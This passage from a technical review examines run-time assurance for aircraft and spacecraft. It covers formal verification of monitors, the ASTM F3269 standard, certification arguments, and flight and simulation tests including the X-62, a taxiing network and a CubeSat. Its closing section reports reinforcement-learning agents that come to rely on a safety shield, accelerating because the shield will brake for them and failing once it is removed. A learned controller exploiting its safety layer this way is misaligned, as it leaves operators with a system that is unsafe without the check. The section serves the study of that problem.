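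Herencia-Zapana and colleagues estimate that the saving would grow to 51 per cent for 50 requirements, with 87 hours instead of 179. The 179 hours are scaled up from the 25 hours measured in the experiment, which covered seven requirements. Scaling the formal process in the same way gives 136 hours, a 24 per cent saving. The rest of the estimated saving assumes that engineers would get faster with practice. This is plausible, but the experiment used only one engineer and did not test it.

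The requirements tool also flagged an undefined term and a quantity attached to the wrong kind of object, errors that the conventional database does not check for. GE then used CoCoSim, a NASA tool, to check six parts of the design model against contracts derived from the requirements. It proved that four parts met their contracts and found counterexamples for the other two. The engineers had not limited the size of a geofence adequately, and their position calculations were not precise enough at its edge. After they corrected these problems, CoCoSim proved all six. GE still planned to generate monitors from FRET requirements and compare that process with the conventional one.

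### Searches that stop at five

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* describes a 2025 project at Polytechnique Montréal that took collision avoidance software for drones through most of the development process required by DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The team refined 19 system requirements into 32 low-level ones, detailed enough to guide programming. They checked the requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches a model for cases that break a stated rule.

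Early in the search, Alloy found a case in which the system identified a collision threat but didn't manoeuvre. The English requirements had not stated when a manoeuvre should begin or which threat took priority if there were several. The team rewrote them and ran the check again. Alloy found no counterexamples when the team checked the low-level requirements against the higher-level ones.

That result is not a general proof, because Alloy searches only up to a chosen size. When it finds no counterexample, it reports only that the assertion "may be valid". The published checks ran "for 5", which allows up to five objects of each kind, so they would miss a failure in the threat-ranking rule that occurred only when six aircraft approached at once. The checks also used whole numbers from −8 to 7. That range is too small for the required detection distance of 20 nautical miles or the 110-degree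 field on each side, so the model must have represented these limits in some other way.

The team used another tool, SPIN, to check the software's architecture against formulas in temporal logic. One of them was

$$\Box(\text{traffic detected} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{manoeuvre commanded}).$$

Like the follower's mistranslated takeover rule, it has no deadline. It also requires a manoeuvre for every aircraft detected, even one 20 nautical miles away and leaving. This contradicts the project's requirement to avoid unnecessary manoeuvres.

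All 44 tests of the finished code passed, but an initial coverage run with simulated inputs had exercised only 62 per cent of the statements and 39 per cent of the branches in the file that chooses the manoeuvre. The team expected more specialised tests to improve this. In its compliance table, the team marked the result of software integration as complete and correct, but it wrote in the text that it had not fully carried out the integration phase.

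### A correct monitor for the wrong rule

A proof that code matches a requirement holds even if the requirement is wrong. For example, the well-clear monitor reads its distance and time limits from the aircraft's other software. CopilotVerifier's proof applies to any limits, so it would still hold if somebody set the minimum distance to zero.

A less obvious danger in GE's geofence requirement is that it doesn't specify where the corners of the fence are measured from. The monitor must count the edges of the fence that meet a certain condition and report that the aircraft is inside if the count is odd. The condition uses the aircraft's north-south position but not its east-west position, which works if the corners are measured from the aircraft. Another GE document may specify that they are.

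Suppose a programmer measures the corners from a ground station at the centre of a fence 100 metres square. An aircraft one kilometre due east of the station would get a count of one, so the monitor would report that it is inside. A proof that the code follows the requirement would succeed. Tests generated from the requirement could also pass, because their expected answer would be wrong in the same way.

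A simulated flight would expose the error at once, provided that somebody used a map, not the requirement, to decide whether the aircraft was inside. Engineers could also replay a recorded flight with good position data through the inverted bearing rule, and the alarms would show that something was wrong. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* describes a case study in which monitors generated from formalised requirements identified violations while the system was running. After such a violation, engineers have to find out whether the system or the requirement is at fault.

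Simulation includes only the sensor errors, delays and vehicle behaviour that its designers thought of. Flight tests use the actual sensors, computer and aircraft. GE's monitor reports a geofence violation only after three consecutive positions outside the fence, so that a single bad reading doesn't trigger a recovery. If positions arrived once a second, a drone flying at 20 m/s could be almost 60 metres past the fence before the monitor reacted. A proof can confirm that the monitor waits for three readings, but engineers need flight data to find out how often a shorter wait would cause nuisance activations and how much further the drone travels before it turns back.

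Flight tests can sample only a few of the situations that a proof covers, and their value depends on what the testers record. Scott and colleagues describe the evidence that justified flying the Langley monitors, but they don't report how many warnings in flight were correct, false or missed. Those counts would help show whether the team had chosen the right properties to monitor.

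## What do the aerospace standards ask for?

Proofs, tests and flight data help bring an aircraft into service only if an aviation authority accepts them as evidence. The main industry standard for run-time assurance is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, now in its second edition (2021).

F3269 contains 32 numbered requirements but sets almost no values. For example, it requires designers to define bounds that keep the aircraft safe, but leaves them to work out the distances and speeds. Designers need hazard analysis to adapt each general requirement to their own aircraft and fill in the missing values. They then verify and validate the result.

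### The components

F3269 adds an input manager to the basic design of two controllers, a monitor and a switch, and allows several monitors and backup controllers. The primary controller, which the standard calls the Complex Function, may be "unassured", meaning there is too little evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour. Every other component must be assured.

**The input manager** checks data in two ways before the monitor and the backup controllers use it. Data conditioning catches values that are impossible in themselves, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements using a known model of how they should relate. Suppose the follower's measured gap drops from 140 to 128 metres in a tenth of a second, while a second sensor gives a closing speed of 20 m/s. Both distances are plausible, but the drop implies a closing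 speed of 120 m/s, so at least one sensor is wrong.

The standard blurs this distinction by giving a range check on a compass reading as an example of dynamic consistency. A designer who followed the example instead of the definition would miss the faulty gap.

**The monitor** may watch the primary controller's commands, the command that reaches the aircraft, the aircraft's behaviour, or any combination of these. It must be able to switch from the primary controller to a backup, from one backup to another, and back to the primary controller.

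**The switch** must obey only the monitor, and exactly one controller must supply the output at all times.

A backup controller, or Recovery Function, must use only assured data and have a command ready when the monitor selects it. It should also report when it can't provide one. F3269 lists this reporting as a numbered requirement but words it with "should", which the standard defines as a recommendation. A separate mandatory requirement to detect and handle component failures probably covers this case.

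F3269 covers several RTA systems on one aircraft only if they don't compete for the same output. Two independent systems, one for avoiding the ground and one for avoiding other aircraft, would not qualify if both command the flight controls. The designers would instead need one system with two monitors and an arbitrator, which picks a single manoeuvre when the monitors' recommendations conflict, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a descent to avoid traffic. The designers must set the order of priority themselves, but the standard suggests choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest-risk outcome.

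The rule that the output must have one source suits switching designs better than filtering designs, which modify the primary controller's command. To meet the rule, designers could perhaps treat the filter as a backup controller that receives the primary controller's command through the input manager. Blending is harder to fit to the rule, because a weighted average always has two sources.

### Two limits and four outcomes

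F3269 distinguishes two limits. The *predefined bounds* are the limits of safe operation, and crossing them means the RTA system has failed. The *Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold* is the takeover threshold, which designers derive from the bounds so that the backup controller has enough room to act. The follower's bound is 30 metres. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, its takeover threshold is 150.5 metres, which allows for half a second of delay.

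The bound is fixed in this example, while the threshold changes with speed. F3269 allows either limit to change during operation, but warns that a limit the computer has to recalculate continually may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

The two limits lead to four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Example with the follower |
|---|---|---|
| a | The system never crosses the threshold | The primary controller matches the leader's speed at 200 metres |
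| b | It crosses the threshold, recovers and hands back control | The backup controller brakes, opens the gap to 60 metres and hands over |
| c | It crosses the threshold and stays between the two limits | The leader keeps slowing down, and the backup controller can only hold the gap just above 30 metres |
| d | It crosses both limits | The brakes deliver half their force, and the gap falls below 30 metres |

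Scenario c counts as safe operation even if the follower never resumes its mission, whereas scenario d counts as a failure even if the follower stops closing at 29 metres and hits nothing.

### The coverage rule

An RTA system protects an aircraft only where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup controller can deal with it. F3269 turns this into a calculation. For each backup controller $i$, designers work out the set of operating conditions $D_{RF_i}$ in which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor $j$, they work out the set $D_{M_j}$ in which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is

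$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right).$$

The symbol $\bigcup$ joins the sets together, and $\cap$ keeps only the conditions that belong to both results.

Suppose a delivery drone is meant to fly at any height up to 120 metres, and flies slowly below 30. It has two monitors and two backup controllers:

| Component | Heights covered (m) |
|---|---|
| Monitor A, which uses a laser height sensor | 0–50 |
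| Monitor B, which uses satellite positions and a terrain map | 60–120 |
| Backup 1, which lands the drone from slow flight | 0–30 |
| Backup 2, which opens a parachute | 40–120 |

The monitors cover 0–50 and 60–120 metres, and the backup controllers cover 0–30 and 40–120 metres, so the system covers 0–30, 40–50 and 60–120 metres. Between 30 and 40 metres, monitor A can detect a dive but neither backup can stop it. Between 50 and 60 metres, the parachute would work, but no monitor would trigger it.

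Designers must ensure that the RTA system operates only within its coverage. The drone could not climb from 20 to 80 metres under its primary controller, because it would pass through both gaps. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can either develop new monitors and backup controllers for such gaps or forbid operation there.

The equation can also overstate the protection, because it treats detection and recovery separately. Suppose monitor A needs one second to detect a dive at 10 m/s. If the dive begins at 45 metres, the drone is at 35 metres when the monitor reacts, which is too low for the parachute. The drone therefore has no real protection from fast dives that begin between 40 and 50 metres. To avoid this, designers have to include the detection delay when they work out each backup controller's set. The equation doesn't show this step, although designers must account for all delays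 under a separate requirement.

Interlocks create gaps in time as well as in height. The aircraft has no recovery coverage while an interlock blocks every backup controller. Under F3269 the primary controller is part of the RTA system, so a strict reading would not allow an unverified controller to stay in command during the interlock. That rule would have prohibited the inspector spacecraft's 20-second interlock, during which the spacecraft drifted towards its target. The F-16 can't meet such a rule during refuelling, because its primary controller is the pilot.

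### Obligations and recommendations

"Shall" marks an obligation in F3269 and "should" a recommendation. The main ones are:

| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Quantify and address every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery | Choose margins that keep the system within its bounds |
| Switching | Prevent adverse transients | Prevent frequent switching back and forth |
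| Coverage | Calculate it and use the system only within it | |
| Output | Have exactly one source at all times | |
| Component failures | Detect and handle them | Consider whether the backup controllers are available |
| False alarms | | Define an acceptable rate and set the threshold to meet it |
| Primary controller | | Do not use RTA to make up for poor design |

An adverse transient is a harmful jolt or swing when control passes from one source to another. The standard doesn't specify how large a jolt is harmful, so designers must choose a limit, and their choice affects the takeover threshold. In the example, the follower's command jumps from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 2 m/s². Spreading that change evenly over one second would smooth the takeover, but the follower would cover another 21 metres in that second, and the threshold would rise from 150.5 to about 172 metres.

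F3269 sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A follower whose monitor took over at 1,000 metres, far earlier than necessary, could still meet every mandatory requirement. Auto GCAS's developers, by contrast, ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. Their experience suggests that designers should treat the standard's recommendation on false alarms as mandatory, at least when a pilot can turn the system off.

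Once designers have set a maximum false-alarm rate, they can test whether the system meets it. If the specification allows one false alarm in 100 flight hours, the rule used earlier for failures requires about 300 hours without a false alarm for 95 per cent confidence. The designers would also have to define a false alarm, for instance by adopting the 1.5-second criterion from the F-16.

F3269 also does not limit how often a backup may have to take over from the primary controller. That limit has to come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

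### What changed from the 2017 edition

The first edition was ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The second, broader edition was still written mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It allows a person to act as the primary or backup controller.

A marked-up comparison, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows other changes:

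- The 2017 edition defined a Complex Function as software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The 2021 edition includes any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance practices. An ordinary car component can now qualify, however predictable it is.
- In 2017 the monitor watched only the state of the aircraft. It may now check the primary controller's output directly as well.
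- "Pedigreed" components became "assured" ones, and the "hard" and "soft" limits became the predefined bounds and the trigger threshold.
- The 2017 edition advised manufacturers to "strive to minimize" nuisance activations. The 2021 edition advises designers to define an acceptable rate, which testers can check.
- The 2017 edition recommended keeping the backup controller's commands as simple as practicable. The corresponding recommendations in 2021 leave this out, although simplicity was the original reason for trusting the backup.

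The older edition also usefully broke down delays, which the new definitions don't do. Its *response time* was the sum of the delays in the input, the decision and the start of the recovery, and its *recovery time* added the manoeuvre itself. Suppose the follower's half-second consists of 0.1 seconds for the input, 0.1 for the decision and 0.3 for the controls to move. Full braking from 21 m/s then takes another 10.5 seconds, so the response time is 0.5 seconds and the recovery time is 11 seconds.

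The 2021 edition is still in force. ASTM International listed it as active in 2026.

### How a component gets its assurance level

F3269 requires designers to develop each protecting component to "the necessary level of assurance" but doesn't say what that level is. It relies on other standards for the answer:

| Document | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 | Development of aircraft and their systems | B (2023) |
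| ARP4761 | Methods of safety assessment | A (2023) |
| DO-178 | Airborne software | C (2011) |
| DO-254 | Airborne electronic hardware | Original (2000) |
| DO-333 | Formal methods as evidence under DO-178C | Original (2011) |

F3269 still cites the previous editions of the first two. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains parts of the newer ARP4754B but adds no regulatory requirements.

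The level follows from the consequences of a failure:

1. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and the ways in which each could fail. For the follower, one function is to keep its distance from the leader, and one failure is to accelerate towards it.
2. They classify the worst effect of each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. A collision that destroys the aircraft is catastrophic.
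3. They assign the function a development assurance level. On large aircraft, the levels run from A for catastrophic failures to E for those without effect on safety.
4. They allocate the function to pieces of software and hardware, and give each piece a level. DO-178C and DO-254 then specify the work that each level requires.

The follower's primary controller would need level A without RTA. RTA allows it to have a lower level, but the protecting components then need level A.

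Level A requires testers to show, among other things, that each condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome. This suits conventional software, whose behaviour depends on many such decisions. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a handful of tests could achieve full coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network controls the aircraft.

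For the lightest class of small aeroplanes, typically with a single piston engine, the FAA's advisory circular 23.1309-1E accepts level C software, rather than level A, where a failure would be catastrophic. It also accepts one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours. That target is a thousand times less strict than the one for airliners, but showing by testing alone that a system meets it would still take three million hours without a failure. Small aircraft also have their own assessment standard, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2026).

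DO-333 allows formal analysis, such as the proofs described earlier, to count towards approval in place of some of the reviews and tests in DO-178C. To use it this way, engineers must justify that the method of analysis is sound, state its assumptions, and show that the formal version of each requirement is correct. The last condition addresses errors such as the missing deadline in the formal takeover rule, which a careful comparison with the original sentence would reveal even if the proof succeeded.

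F3269 doesn't cover hardware and software integration, so evidence that the monitor runs on time on the real flight computer also has to come from the other standards.

### The case for a different route to certification

The strongest practical argument for RTA is that certification can be expensive enough to keep safety equipment out of aircraft. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument for light aircraft, which the FAA certifies under Part 23 of its regulations. The team included staff from the FAA, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

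Hook and colleagues estimate that a person in an American light aircraft was more than 11 times as likely to be killed per mile as a person in a car. Loss of control caused over 40 per cent of the fatal accidents. They cite a government and industry committee's finding that autopilots would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud. But installing a simple autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, which could be more than the aircraft was worth.

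They propose using a cheap, uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor. If the autopilot steers towards a dangerous condition, the monitor disconnects it and the pilot takes over. The case for approving this system rests on four arguments:

- The pilot is trained and legally responsible for the aircraft's safety.
- Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
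- The autopilot can't engage, or stay engaged, outside a safe range of flight conditions.
- The monitor disconnects the autopilot early enough for the pilot to keep the aircraft inside that range.

The fourth argument is the weakest because it depends on how the pilot reacts. Autopilots are expected to help most at night and in cloud, where pilots become disoriented and lose control. If a monitor disconnects the autopilot there, the pilot who has to take over may be disoriented. Hook and colleagues recognise this problem. They require evidence that the pilot has enough time to respond, and suggest a parachute as an alternative backup.

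F3269's ground collision example treats the pilot as the *unassured* function, since even a licensed pilot can be disoriented or incapacitated. When the pilot is the backup controller, however, the definition of a Recovery Function requires the pilot to be *assured*. A licence isn't enough to provide that assurance, for the same reason it isn't enough in the ground collision example. Designers who rely on the pilot to take over therefore need evidence about that particular takeover, including how much warning the pilot gets and how quickly pilots respond.

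The same group's early tests on a small unmanned aircraft support this. The testers fed its autopilot unreliable position data, and the monitor handed control to a human pilot whenever the position jumped too far. The handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The team concluded that pilots need prompt and forceful alerts.

Hook and colleagues also answer the more general objection that it's reckless to fly software without testing it exhaustively. They say nobody tests conventional flight software exhaustively either. Its developers follow checklists and quality procedures that raise confidence without proving the absence of errors. This is a fair point about current practice, but those procedures have a long record in service, and an RTA system has to earn the same confidence by other means. Hook and colleagues concede that their approach departs from DO-178C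 in many ways, that each departure needs an explicit argument, and that authorities would need much more data before deciding.

### A comparison on an electric air taxi

Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on paper in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, with joint funding from NASA and the FAA. They developed an outline flight control system for a conceptual electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft from Uber's air taxi project, using both the conventional and the RTA route.

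In the RTA version, highly automated landing software has a low assurance level. The monitor, the switch and a simpler set of flight controls have a high level. The simpler controls leave more of the work to the pilot, and they take over if the automated software is about to violate a safety requirement.

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the RTA route offers advantages and gives equivalent safety results. They found that what the industry calls assurance "objectives" are mostly activities, such as reviews and tests, with no defined result to measure. They therefore based the equivalence on qualitative levels of confidence, which they derived from current practice, and compared the activities that each design needed to reach them. This comparison shows that RTA can satisfy the reasoning behind current practice, but it can't show that the two aircraft would have the same accident rate.

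The result also depends on the pilot's skill. Peterson and colleagues assume that air taxi companies would start with highly trained pilots, who could cope when the automation gave way to simpler controls. Less experienced pilots would follow once the automated software had matured. Those pilots couldn't rely on the simpler controls as a backup, so the operator would need either a more capable backup or enough evidence to certify the automated software itself. RTA could help the companies collect that evidence, but on these assumptions it doesn't remove the need for it.

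According to F3269, another benefit is that designers can update the primary controller after certification with few changes to the approval. This holds as long as the new version stays within the assumptions behind the monitor. If a software update lets the delivery drone dive at 15 m/s instead of 10, designers have to repeat the coverage calculation.

### Where the authorities stand

FAA staff contributed to the 2016 proposal and to F3269 itself, but their involvement is not official acceptance. F3269 states that, when it was written, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. According to the 2017 edition, the standard was expected to become one acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one.

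The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's regulator, focuses mainly on the trustworthiness of the AI system, whereas F3269 concentrates on the components around it. EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but postpones reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

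EASA's technical guidance covers more than the proposed rules. The latest draft of its concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In those cases, a pilot can't serve as the backup controller. At a regional meeting in September, EASA (2026) still presented both the first regulatory proposal and the concept paper as proposals.

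Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as initially limiting how critical an AI system may be and restricting systems that continue to learn in service. F3269 is more permissive. One of its appendices describes a machine-learning autopilot that, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, keeps learning in flight, with an RTA system as the first protection and the pilot as the second. Under EASA's approach, much would depend on whether the agency accepts that a verified monitor makes the network it checks less critical.

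SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are also jointly developing a standard for the learned component itself, which will be numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what such a standard would need. The new standard could complement F3269 by giving developers a recognised way to show that a network is reliable enough that the run-time assurance system will rarely have to intervene.

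The standard is running late. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a flight controller, with penalties like those in the Have Leash requirements, will therefore wait longer for guidance than those who use other kinds of machine learning.

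## How well has run-time assurance worked with pilots and learned controllers?

The standards describe the evidence that an RTA system needs, and flight tests and simulations have begun to provide some of it. Auto GCAS has the longest record, but its primary controller is always a pilot and it acts only in emergencies. In newer experiments, a pilot tries to violate the safety limits or a neural network is in control. These experiments variously measure safety, task performance and user ratings. Good performance or high ratings are not evidence of safety, because a vehicle can stay within its limits and still do its job badly, and people can like a system that doesn't protect them.

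### Guardrails on a modified F-16

Guardrails is an RTA system that blends the primary controller's command with the backup controller's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes five test flights of the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. An AI agent can fly the X-62, but in these tests a human pilot was the primary controller.

The backup controller turns the aircraft through 180 degrees at a constant altitude. An implicit monitor simulates this turn to its end and finds the smallest margin $h$ to any limit along the way. The margin determines the backup controller's weight, $\lambda$:

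$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}, \qquad u_{\text{act}} = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{b}}.$$

The designer chooses the positive number $\beta$. Suppose the follower's primary controller commands +2 m/s², its backup controller commands −2 m/s², and $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre. At a margin of 50 metres, the backup has a weight of 8 per cent and the follower accelerates at 1.7 m/s². At 14 metres the commands cancel, as Jäger and colleagues warned, but the backup's weight keeps rising as the margin shrinks and reaches 100 per cent at the edge of the safe set. The developers cite a proof that this keeps the aircraft in the safe set if it behaves like its model.

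They chose blending to save computing time, because a comparable filter would have to calculate how the simulated path changes with each of the eight variables in the aircraft model.

During the tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
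| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed between them, but bobbed up and down near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Position and altitude stayed within limits, with slight load overshoots |

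The team counted all 14 test points as successes, although the load factor exceeded 4 g in some of them. Under F3269, crossing a predefined bound is a failure, however small the excess, so Guardrails failed those tests unless the 4 g figure already included a buffer. The overshoots can hardly have endangered an aircraft that can turn at nearly 9 g, but they show where the model was inaccurate. Guardrails limited the load factor it commanded, and its model represented the aircraft as following that command smoothly, whereas the real controls overshot. The developers suggest a stricter limit on the command or a more detailed model.

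The combined tests also show that enforcing one limit can leave less margin for enforcing another. In one test, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the geofence. Holding altitude at that bank takes $1/\cos 75° \approx 3.9$ g, which leaves only 0.1 g for pulling away from the altitude floor.

Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. By the rule used earlier, they support only the claim that the rate is below about one in five, even if we ignore the overshoots. But the pilot was trying to cause a violation each time, so each test was harder than ordinary flying.

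Performance was less satisfactory. Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The aircraft bobbed because the weight $\lambda$ fluctuated as the pilot pushed down and the backup pushed back. A steeper rise in $\lambda$ would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot. The team preferred to leave the pilot some control, and $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test. At the geofence it came close to 1, so the pilot had almost no control.

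None of the tests involved avoiding another aircraft. The developers list that as future work. It would require a different backup manoeuvre and a margin based on the distance between the two aircraft.

### AI agents on the same aircraft

The X-62 has also flown under AI agents, in more demanding situations than the Guardrails tests. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes 21 test flights for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The flights included mock dogfights in which an AI agent and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other. Lockheed Martin later tested an agent that evades missiles. According to Army Recognition, the company trained it on billions of simulated missions, then flew it through more than a hundred test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that test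 pilots are on board to disengage the agent.

In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62 towards another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to run-time assurance. It tested both an outside supplier's agent and "enhanced safety rules" that prevent an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits its users set (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

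These accounts are evidence that AI agents can fly a fighter, but they don't report how often a safety system or a pilot had to override an agent, or what would have happened without the override. Without that information, a safe flight could mean that the agent behaved well, that an override prevented an accident, or that nothing dangerous came up.

### A taxiing network with a deliberate defect

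Collins Aerospace's demonstration of an aircraft taxiing guided by a neural network, mentioned earlier for its contracts, gives more detail about the protection. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network of this kind. It has about 100 layers and uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller, not the network, turns these estimates into steering commands.

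Such a network needs protection. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which Boeing's experimental taxiing network would fail. They found some that made the aircraft stray far from the centreline or leave the runway. Retraining the network on these cases removed several failures, but not all.

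The RTA version Cofer describes has three independent ways of estimating the distance from the centreline. The system prefers satellite navigation. If that is missing or less accurate, it uses conventional image processing to find the painted line. If neither is available, it measures acceleration and works forward from the last good estimate. The system then uses the predicted position to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

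The slow command reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. At half the speed, the same braking stops the aircraft in a quarter of the distance, so the system can wait longer before halting it. During that time, the network may recover or the monitor's estimate may improve. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when normal taxiing can resume.

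The team trained the network badly to make it fail. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe.

This is evidence that the monitor can catch a gross defect. It doesn't show how often the system would stop an aircraft with a well-trained network, because Cofer gives no intervention rates. Those rates matter as much as the rescues, because avoiding unnecessary stops was one of the demonstration's two safety goals.

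Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the network. The monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to leave the runway, which takes less accuracy than steering along the centreline. The network may therefore still be needed for steering, even if conventional image processing can find the centreline reliably enough for the monitor.

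The project then moved on to collision avoidance in the air, and in 2022 its team flew a collision avoidance network with run-time assurance. Cofer (2023) summarises a formal analysis of a Boeing network for this task. The network always turned away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft that was already at the minimum distance, so a verified backup controller would have to handle such cases.

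NASA has flown drones with an RTA system independent of an "unassured" autopilot (Ancel, 2024). An unassured autopilot can be ordinary software, so these flights are not necessarily evidence about learned controllers.

### A neural network in orbit

A learned controller has also steered a real spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a 6U CubeSat, the same size as the satellite in the 2016 verification study. The controller, a neural network, chose where the satellite should point, and a conventional system turned it. The network had learned to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

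The team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator and eight that added the satellite's attitude control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

As the satellite orbited, the Sun moved towards the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away. It correctly put safety before performance, keeping the sensor pointed away from the Sun throughout even though the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds.

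The team also tested a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. On the flight data, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. This is a useful warning about performance, but it would make a poor takeover rule, because a monitor that removed the network at 900 seconds would have replaced a controller that was about to act correctly.

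Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the RTA system to a later paper. The result in orbit therefore shows that this network could avoid the Sun, but it doesn't show that RTA would have protected the satellite from a network that couldn't.

### Training behind a shield

Engineers can also use RTA while training an agent with reinforcement learning. With *shielding*, an RTA system checks every action and replaces or adjusts the unsafe ones. An agent training on a real vehicle can then make mistakes without wrecking it, provided each attempt starts from a safe state.

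The drawback is that the agent can come to rely on the shield. If the follower's agent is rewarded for reaching the leader quickly, it does best by accelerating all the time, because the shield will brake for it. The same behaviour ends in a collision once the shield is removed. Designers can discourage this reliance by subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested for dependence by training 880 agents in simulation. They varied the type of RTA, the learning algorithm and the way the agent learned of an intervention, and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. The agents either balanced a pendulum or docked a 12-kilogram spacecraft, moving in two or three dimensions. Afterwards, each agent performed its task with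 RTA on and with it off. The following success rates are for one learning algorithm and an implicit switching design:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with RTA on | Success with RTA off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
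| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that the penalty makes this less likely. They attribute the difference between agents to the random starting point, citing the wide spread of the results. The spread in success rates doesn't support this explanation. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, and any set of such outcomes that averages 34 per cent has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is what they report. The standard deviation would be the same whether a third of the agents always succeeded or every agent succeeded a third of the time.

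Success here means docking slowly enough. This mixes performance with safety, because an agent that runs out of time also fails. The agents' scores give more information about safety. Under the published scoring rules, an agent that never breaks the speed limit can't score below about −3.3, even if it fails and needs constant intervention. Without RTA, the two-dimensional agents trained without a penalty averaged −22.4, so they must have broken the limit often.

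The RTA system was meant to enforce the speed limit, but the same check raises doubt about whether it did. The three-dimensional agents trained without a penalty scored −33.3 on average with RTA on, so either the system failed to enforce the limit or the scoring differed from the published rules.

### Does dependence matter?

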